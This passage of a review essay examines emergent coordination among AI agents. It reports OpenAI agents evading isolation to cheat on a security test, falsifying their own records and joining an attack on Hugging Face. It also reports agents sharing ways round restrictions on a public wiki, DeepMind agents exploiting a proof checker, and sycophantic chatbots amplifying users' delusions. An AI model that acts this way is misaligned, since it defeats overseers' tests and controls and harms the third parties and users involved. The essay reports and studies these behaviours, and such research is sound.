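The percentages aren't strictly comparable. *The Moltbook Illusion*, for example, counted only comments on posts and had collected 11.6 per cent of all comments, so it would have missed many exchanges. Timing also limits the evidence on norms, because Li and colleagues' data ended on 8 February, the day before the token posts flooded the site. Even in later data, the complaints would hardly have affected their averages, because they made up only 886 of more than a million posts.

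The studies also differed in what they measured. Li and colleagues tested whether individual agents changed in a lasting way. An agent that complains about spam, for example, is responding to its current context and may write exactly as before once the spam is gone. De Marzo and colleagues described the whole population, whose statistics can look human even if no individual changes. Agents may therefore have reacted to what they read, and together produced human-like patterns, while few of them changed in a lasting way.

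Moltbook also lacked some of the conditions under which agents had formed conventions in the laboratory. The site offered no points for agreement and did not ensure that agents remembered one another. Agents with better memories or a reason to cooperate might be socialised, even though those on Moltbook were not in its first two weeks.

The effect of votes remains the main point of dispute, and an experiment could settle it. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a study of a human site in which researchers assigned votes at random and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. On Moltbook, researchers could give extra votes to randomly chosen posts, make sure the agents that wrote them saw the votes, and compare what those agents wrote next with the posts of agents that received no extra votes. They could also show agents a recorded feed, as in the counterfactual test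 described earlier, to find out whether the complaints about spam required live partners or whether reading spam was enough.

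## Unplanned cooperation among OpenAI's agents in 2026

Agents on Moltbook could talk to one another but had no common task. In July 2026, many of the agents that OpenAI was testing faced the same problem, but OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

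Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is by OpenAI. The other is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and actions, so they could often see why an agent took up a practice, which nobody could see on Moltbook.

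### How the board grew

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own closed environment. But they all used the same internal store of software packages, where they could notice traces of each other's activity. Late on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible used the store to post a short request for ideas. As others joined, one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 had posted 1,953.

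The request for ideas is hard to follow without background, but METR found that agents often understood such terse messages at once. The investigators suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Their similarity also led to parallel discoveries. Another board had appeared about five hours before the main one, without the main board's founder knowing. The founder then misjudged its own influence, concluding that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously.

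Messages on the main board began with the letters "zz", which put them at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order. The founder may have got the idea from an unrelated entry whose name started that way. A typical message then gave its type (such as a question, request or result), the sender, the addressee and where to reply. Agents usually named themselves after their tasks and kept the same name. The table shows other practices that developed, with METR's counts. The figures are approximate because the categories overlap and the investigators sorted the messages with automatic text patterns.

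| Practice | When it began | Messages or files by the end of 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from one named agent to another | Evening of 8 July | 24,778 |
| Files split across many entries | Morning of 9 July | 5,161 |
| Assignments, holds, vetoes and similar messages | By the morning of 9 July | 3,810 |
| Mailboxes | Evening of 9 July | 19,504 |
| Signed messages | Morning of 13 July | 429 |

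### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The use of mailboxes failed at first and then spread. By the evening of 9 July, the board's main list had become too long to read easily. One agent set up a separate place for messages to itself and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem and created an inbox, apparently unaware of the first attempt. Within minutes, it went to reply to an agent that was probably working on the same task, found that this agent had no inbox, and went back to the main list.

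The colleague used the new inbox about five hours later and then created its own. About three hours after that, another agent opened an inbox. Seven minutes later, an agent with no known connection to the earlier ones inspected that inbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention" and set up its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest case in which the investigators could clearly see an agent copying the idea, since agents might have invented each of the previous inboxes independently.

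Agents also developed rules about who could change what. One team kept a file that only its owner was allowed to write to. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, a teammate with a backup weighed the rule against the harm of leaving the file missing. It remembered that another agent had waited a set time before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown and restored the file after receiving no veto. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and held back its own changes.

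A veto could also stop an agent from doing something it was considering. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for either consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because the email would probably be unwanted, and the first agent dropped it. Both agents were taking part in far more serious misconduct at the time, so the exchange is weak evidence of their general standards. It does show that agents sometimes treated a peer's message as binding.

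Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Anyone could post under any name, so some agents responded by attaching cryptographic signatures that readers could check against the sender's published key. At least 19 agents published keys within about two and a half hours. But nothing proved who had first claimed a name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. The practice still outlasted its first users, as other agents that found the board after 13 July took it up and sent many more signed messages.

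### Coordinators and volunteers

Some agents gave out far more work than others, though nobody had appointed a leader. About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. The founder sent this successor a file of notes and handed over its own projects. The successor wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that these made up about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, with the share falling from roughly 20 per cent at first to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Agents that accepted work often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

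Most assignments on the board came from other agents, so it was not a single chain of command. OpenAI also unintentionally influenced the agents' organisation by giving them very different budgets. An agent able to run for days could manage long projects, while one near its limit had few options for its remaining time.

Coordinators used this difference when an experiment could end the run of whichever agent tried it. The successor assigned recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the information "saves hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that fairness favoured going ahead, but the investigators are not certain that it went ahead.

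Many of these seemingly altruistic volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had come across answers by improper means and thought an automatic check would disqualify them. OpenAI had not used such a check, so some of them may have given up runs they could have passed. Agents with more at stake were less consistent. The agent that first proposed one risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before the end because it judged the danger to its task greater than the benefit to the others. But another was persuaded to stop early even though it had a very large budget left.

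The agents' stated motives were also mixed. METR used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in learning how the test was scored, 25 as following a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The investigators did not notice any agents using others' work without contributing, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

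### How coordination broke down

Holds and vetoes worked only when agents gave each other time to use them. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and carried on. Another found that somebody had changed a shared project despite its request to hold, and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague. Some agents set off their own alarms by accident and apologised for the confusion.

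The agents also spread bad forecasts. Their environments restarted from time to time, often in waves. Many agents first blamed memory shortages, until others reported restarts without a shortage. Some then inferred a restart schedule from a handful of cases. One warned its colleagues about a coming wave and persuaded them to speed up their plans, but the wave did not come. Eventually, an agent built a system that recorded when restarts occurred, which provided better evidence.

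Restarting an agent returned it to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the shared board. One agent found messages there that it had evidently written but could not remember sending.

The agents also shared errors, and the one that wasted the most work was about the scoring. Within hours, they had worked out how to get answers that would have passed. But after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly concluded that the scoring would also check how they got the answers. The founder included this belief in its notes to the successor, and other agents warned newcomers about the check. Over the following days, much of the agents' work went into getting round it. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

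### Whether a single agent could have done it

According to METR, the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. These included building altered versions of many of the test's programs, learning something about how the scoring worked, developing tools that falsified parts of agents' own records, and building shared infrastructure.

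The information about scoring is the best evidence for this claim. Some of it became available only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent that collected it could never use it. Another agent had to receive it, but the two didn't need to run at the same time. A later copy of the same agent could have read the result in a lasting file, so a series of agents working one after another might have been enough.

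The falsified records are weaker evidence, because at least three agents seem to have managed a simple version on their own before the one whose method spread. One of the three stopped about 22 seconds after succeeding, probably because it had damaged its own system. The other two don't seem to have published anything easy to reuse, whereas the later agent posted a ready-made package. At least a dozen agents then helped develop the method, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results. A single agent could therefore take the first step, but the spread of the method and much of its improvement came through the board.

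With 1,200 agents, some would probably have made rare discoveries without cooperating, but without a board the others would not have learned of those discoveries or built on them. Nobody has reported comparing the group's results with the pooled results of the same agents running separately. The investigators acknowledge that they would need more experiments to tell how difficult some milestones were. They add that the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

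The investigators also relied heavily on AI analysts because the transcripts were too long to read, often running to millions of tokens each. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, search and summarise the transcripts. These copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and how coordinated the agents were, and can't rule out deliberate deception. The message counts are more reliable than the narrative accounts. When the investigators drew 100 messages at random, the analysts found the exact action behind 93 of them and identified a likely author for six more.

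OpenAI set the scope of the review, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The company could also remove confidential details. David Krueger, a responsible AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*) that groups such as METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. The investigators write that they were aware of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting such reviews, but they stand by their conclusions.

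### What training had already supplied

OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few helpers, divide a task among them and exchange information. During training, some agents began to communicate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, perhaps as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. OpenAI believes that the models had generalised from the official tool to these channels, and that training then reinforced the behaviour.

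In this account, three of the four possible origins distinguished earlier were present before the July board existed: a tool that OpenAI designed, collaboration that it deliberately trained, and a side effect that it did not want. The evidence for the side effect is suggestive. OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data that agents should have kept to themselves, rose sharply. But the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that training made agents communicate more and more. OpenAI also describes no comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool.

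Events from May to July provide something close to the memory-erasure test. On 12 May, an agent in training posted a note asking for a missing file. Other agents discovered such notes the next day, and a message board developed. On 6 July, after agents had overloaded and compromised the store that held the messages, OpenAI replaced it, which erased every message. By 8 July, agents were again leaving messages for each other, in a different form. They can't have learned this from the old messages, but they could have learned it in training, because the main model had trained while the earlier board was in use. Training therefore probably made the agents ready to look for other agents and use whatever channel was available.

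Interaction seems to explain more of the organisation that followed. The rebuilt board had no mailboxes or signatures at first, and no instruction had named a coordinator. The models presumably knew about mailboxes, vetoes and signatures from human writing, so the agents didn't have to invent the ideas. But a mailbox is useful only if others write to it, and the fate of the first one shows that a good idea was not enough. Because adoption depended on what other agents did, the mailbox convention is a good candidate for interaction-emergence. Unlike agents in the naming games, which were rewarded for matching each other, these agents got no reward for using the same kind of mailbox. But mailboxes made a crowded board easier to use, so they were less arbitrary than the choice between two letters.

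The coordinators are a more mixed case. The successor got its position partly because of a budget OpenAI had set and partly because it had the same task as the founder, but its assignments affected the board only because other agents accepted them. Repeated runs could show whether the same agent takes charge each time, and giving other agents a recorded copy of the board could show whether they accept its assignments without any live exchange.

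The models used limit how far these findings apply to other agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for traits including persistence and collaboration among agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards off. One can't compare the two models' tendencies to join the board without knowing how many copies of each OpenAI started.

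The test itself also pushed agents towards it. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and some may be impossible. These tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An agent with a solvable task could finish and leave, while one with an impossible task had time to look for other routes and a reason to ask for help.

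Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer, in some cases far longer than its products permit. Longer runs may simply have given them more time to join, without changing their inclinations. An agent with a steady 1 per cent chance per hour of finding and joining the board would have a 5 per cent chance of having joined after five hours and about a 40 per cent chance after 50. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software of its public products can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure on this test. That finding concerns attacks, so it doesn't establish whether agents in ordinary use would start a message board.

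### The German wiki

A similar case had already occurred on the public internet but became known only in September. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They reconstructed about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, a German-language programming site. The agents had a web-research task and were supposed to read the internet without writing on it. Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that the agents asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

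Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents gave themselves 3,700 different names over six weeks, while Nolan says the activity lasted about two months. The number of agents may differ, since one agent can use several names. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent left directions on a backup page for others to find. Activity fell abruptly after visitors apparently linked to OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

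Like the agents on the July board, the wiki agents were copies of models under development that shared a task and communicated through a service meant for something else. But there is much less evidence about the wiki agents, because outsiders could read their posts but not their instructions or private reasoning. As a result, outsiders can't trace a practice from one agent to the next as METR did.

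It is also unclear how so many agents ended up at the same obscure site. DseWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used outside sites. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post by the company noze, describes the wiki as a focal point, meaning an option that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town might both go to the railway station. However, the wiki was not prominent in the way a railway station is, at least to people.

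Copies of one model might still have found it independently by running the same searches and choosing the same result, in the way that 18 of Anthropic's agents gave a code branch the same name.

Later discoveries support a different explanation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried a variety of venues". If so, they could have settled on DseWiki without agreeing on it in advance, by leaving notes in many places and returning to the one where somebody had answered. An early lead would then have grown much as it does in the naming game. If the agents' weights were changing at the time,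 training could have had the same effect by rewarding agents that found answers on DseWiki.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could give isolated copies of the model the same task and a saved version of the web from before the first post. If most of the copies chose DseWiki, their shared dispositions would be enough to explain the meeting place. If they chose different sites, earlier posts must have drawn the agents together.

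### Smaller groups of agents

Attempts to reproduce such cooperation on a small scale are still informal. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared folder and told them to live as long as possible. Each agent could produce only a limited number of tokens but could take more from a common pool. In one session, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000. The agents first raced to empty the pool, then began to leave each other notes about collaborating. The instructions had told them to leave observations and questions in the folder, so it is not surprising that they communicated.

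In another, more informative session, the agents started with 2,000 tokens each and had to sign their messages in a single file. They discovered that they could take tokens from one another, which the instructions didn't mention, and kept promising to collaborate while they did so. One took 1,750 tokens from another. These were single sessions, but they suggest that one reason OpenAI's agents were so generous is that they were sharing discoveries, which an agent still has after sharing, rather than tokens, which it needs to keep running.

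*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper summarised by Clark, describes an experiment with a larger group of agents. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved. Google DeepMind gave them a public bulletin board, private messages and a library that displayed every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating.

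After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the automatic checker, and its method spread through the library and later through private messages. Within 27 more minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34. DeepMind sorted the agents by what they did.

| Response to the flaw | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used it | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
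| Refused and protested or reported it | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Copies of the same model behaved very differently, in most cases because they had not seen the flaw. The 5 per cent that changed their minds are the best evidence of influence among the agents. An accepted proof removed its problem from the pool, so honest agents lost problems they had been working on and saw that nobody punished the cheats. Some concluded that the ban on cheating was a bluff. However, a recorded library full of accepted false proofs might have persuaded a single agent just as well. There was also only one run, so the proportions might differ in another.

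The protesters among DeepMind's agents posted public warnings, filed bug reports and in one case stopped work until somebody restored order. The cheating continued because nobody was monitoring the reports and the agents couldn't remove a false proof. By contrast, METR found only three to six July agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did so, although many of the July agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had nobody to tell. DeepMind's agents had a reporting channel and an explicit rule to defend, but they also ran on a different model, so it is unclear which of these differences made them speak up.

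## Feedback loops between AI systems and their users

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives. Within a conversation, a chatbot and its user each read what the other has just written, so they influence each other more directly than OpenAI's agents did through a shared board. Every reply becomes context for the next, and one turn of the loop takes seconds or minutes. Across a population, a system changes what people believe or do, and weeks or years later its inputs come from those changed people or the data they produce. Across versions, a developer trains the next model on users' reactions to the current one, which may take months.

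### Drift within a conversation

Pan, Jones and colleagues described the fastest loop in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one example, a model writes posts for Twitter, sees its earlier posts in its context and tries to make the next ones more engaging. It succeeds, but the posts also become more toxic. In another, an agent that lacks the funds to pay an invoice moves money from a different account without asking. The researchers called this in-context reward hacking, because the loop leads the model to pursue its built-in goal at the expense of things nobody thought to mention, while its weights stay the same. The models they tested are long out of date, but their warning about testing still applies, because a fixed list of prompts never feeds a model's own outputs back to it.

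Conversations can also drift when nobody has set a goal. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described connecting two instances of the model with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the two soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or messages of empty space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points).

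The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated audits, where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The state is therefore not limited to conversations between two copies of Claude that have no assigned task.

A few conversations used the spiral emoji far more than the rest. It appeared in only 16.5 per cent of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, and one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals in total. Once a context consists largely of spirals, the most likely continuation is another spiral.

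Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave like this, but training must still have contributed. The theme of consciousness can also appear without a partner. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models from three developers claimed to have subjective experience when a prompt told them to keep attending to their own processing. The dialogue seems to have added the progression towards bliss. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did. If every message were 5 per cent more effusive than the one before, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as effusive as the first. The experimenters also contributed by keeping the conversation going. When Anthropic let the models end it, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks but without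 reaching the blissful stage.

Other companies' models can end up in the same state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message dialogues between copies of each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual stage in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't, so the tendency differs even between the two Claude models. The drift wasn't obviously harmful. After these dialogues, the models that had sometimes complied with dangerous requests did so less often, although Grok also refused about six times as many harmless ones. The spiritual content may have contributed little to this change, because a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

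Pairing different models helps separate a model's own tendencies from its partner's influence. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, both with copies of themselves and with each other. Each model's debates with its own copies ended in a characteristic style that recurred across runs. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than those from their debates with copies. The influence was unequal, with GPT-4.1 nano moving about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual style and Claude Haiku about a quarter. Claude Haiku also drew its partners into its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

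A model's characteristic style therefore comes largely from training, and its shift towards a partner's style comes from the interaction. But much of the movement was in other directions, so the result wasn't just an average of the two models. Some models softened their assigned position as they talked, Grok kept its own, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal gradually came to support it, so talking didn't consistently make opinions more extreme.

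### Reinforced delusions

A human partner can interrupt such drift, but can also be carried along by it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who had reported psychological harm from them. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched theirs almost as well as their own labels matched each other. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of users' messages.

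Conversations tended to last much longer after the user or the chatbot had expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who talk for a long time might become attached. The researchers selected users who had come to harm and had no comparison group, so they can't generalise their percentages to ordinary users or establish that the chatbots caused the delusions.

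Simulations can vary sycophancy while holding everything else constant. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, with users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but don't suspect the chatbot of flattery. These users hardly ever spiralled into a false belief with an impartial chatbot, but did so more often as sycophancy increased. A chatbot that invented facts without flattering users also caused some spirals, but fewer.

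A simpler calculation shows how a rational person can be misled. Suppose a user gives a strange idea a probability of 1 in 1,000 and treats each supportive reply as twice as likely if the idea is true. Ten supportive replies multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the probability to about 51 per cent. But if the chatbot supports whatever the user seems to favour, its replies are equally likely whether or not the idea is true, and the probability should stay at 1 in 1,000.

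In such a case, the chatbot's tendency to agree comes from training and the idea comes from the user, but confidence in the idea grows through the interaction, as each takes its lead from the other. Dohnány and colleagues call this "bidirectional belief amplification" and argue that it can also deepen a user's attachment and isolation. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on transcripts from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, found that the characteristic behaviours persist in contemporary chatbots.

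### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also change people who never talk to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. If the bank predicts a high risk, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

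Suppose 20 per cent of borrowers would default even if the bank expected none to, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point through higher interest. If the bank uses each year's default rate as its prediction for the next, then

next rate = 0.2 + 0.5 × present rate.

Starting from a prediction of zero, the rate goes to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and eventually settles at 0.4. This is a fixed point because a prediction of 0.4 leads to a rate of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so updating the prediction no longer changes it. The distance from 0.4 halves every year, so the rate would settle there from any starting point.

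The loop settles because any change in the default rate produces a change only half as large the following year. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, the rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.44 and then 0.73, and everyone would default in the fourth year. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets two mathematical conditions (smoothness and strong convexity). Otherwise, it may never converge.

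At the fixed point, the bank predicts that 40 per cent of borrowers will default and 40 per cent do, so its forecasts look excellent. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would never reveal that the forecasts cause half of these defaults. The bank itself tied interest to predicted risk, and the resulting loop added 20 percentage points to the default rate.

A stable prediction isn't necessarily the best one either, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains in general terms. In this example, the average squared error at the fixed point is

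0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

If the bank instead predicted that nobody would default, a fifth of borrowers would still default, and the average squared error would be 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The error would be smaller even though the forecast would be wrong about the default rate, because cheaper loans make borrowers more predictable. Cheaper loans also help the borrowers, but in other cases a system that profits from predictable people might make them predictable in ways they wouldn't choose.

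### People and AI amplifying a bias

The bank example assumes how strongly people respond, whereas Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. The network chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays.

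The network amplified the bias because the judgements were noisy. If labels are random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad", the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time, which is right 53 per cent of the time. A network that Glickman and Sharot trained on such labels did that. When they instead used accurate labels, with just enough of them switched to make 53 per cent "sad", the network's bias stayed at three percentage points.

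Next, a new group of 50 people judged 300 arrays. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The researchers looked only at people's first answers, so copying the network on a given array couldn't affect the result. The group had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before seeing any of the network's answers. Once they were seeing them, the average was 56.3 per cent, and the bias grew from block to block. Other groups saw answers from people, or answers with a false label.

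| Source of the answers | Label the participants saw | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore mattered. When an answer disagreed with their own, participants changed their minds 33 per cent of the time if they knew they were dealing with the AI, but 11 per cent if they knew they were dealing with people.

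In an experiment with moving dots, a biased algorithm made people's own estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a similar effect. It showed white men in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

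The network's bias towards sadness came from people's judgements rather than its design, and training on noisy data enlarged it. Interacting with the network then gave other people a bias they hadn't shown just before. However, the experiment covered only one turn of the loop, from people to AI to other people. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the last group's judgements, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing or settled, as the default rate did. They also didn't test how long the last group's bias lasted. People may well correct it without the AI, since the first group's bias had mostly faded after the first of its four blocks.

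### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The third loop passes through a developer. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it started to restore the previous version.

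OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a later, more specific account, OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

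Giving user approval more weight can change which reply scores higher, even if users' tastes stay the same. In a hypothetical example, an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The two replies tie at 40 per cent, and the flattering one wins at any higher weight.

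OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard behaviour tests generally had good results, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted that result. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If those clicks favour flattery in training, they will also favour it in the trial, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the mistake.

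There is independent evidence that people favour sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science*, in which such replies increased users' trust in an AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. The same replies made people less willing to repair conflicts with others.

OpenAI deliberately trained the model to seek users' approval, but its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The feedback loop exposed the model to the tastes of a great many users, which no single conversation would have done. But the finished model needed no further interaction to behave sycophantically, so its sycophancy was a side effect of training and wasn't interaction-emergent, much like the shelter-building of the hide-and-seek agents. The rollback stopped the loop before clicks on the more flattering version could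 shape a successor. Because OpenAI hasn't published a version of the update without the new signal, outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed compared with the other changes.

### Whether a person and an AI gain a joint ability

Loops can also be useful. A person who questions an AI's answer, gets a better one and spots a remaining mistake may solve a problem that neither could have solved alone. But people may also do better with an AI just by copying it, and Riedl and Rosas point out that comparing people's results with and without AI can't distinguish copying from solving the problem together.

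Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a study first released in 2025, tried to separate them. They analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants first worked alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. The researchers used a statistical model in which, roughly,

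log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability − question's difficulty,

and gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. After allowing for difficulty, they estimated that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Copying can't easily explain why a partner that did worse than the average person helped so much. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, and an analysis based on information decomposition found a synergistic component.

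People's ability to work alone was only moderately correlated (0.34) with their ability to work with AI. Those whose messages took account of what the AI knew or needed to know did better with it, but no better alone. When the same person did this more on one question than on another, the AI also gave better replies on the question where they did it more. This correlation might just mean that fuller prompts get fuller answers, although the researchers adjusted for effort and some aspects of writing quality.

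Improving on one's own score is a weak standard for a joint ability. A stricter standard, also used for groups of agents, is the pooled result, which counts a success whenever either partner would have succeeded alone. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points. People with strong collaborative ability (one standard deviation above average) beat the pooled result by 7.0 points. This is the best evidence that the exchange itself added something, but the plausible range runs from 0.2 to 13.5 points, so the true advantage might be negligible. The comparison also does not show whether people would have done as well with a second attempt, and the AI with as many attempts as it had in the conversation.

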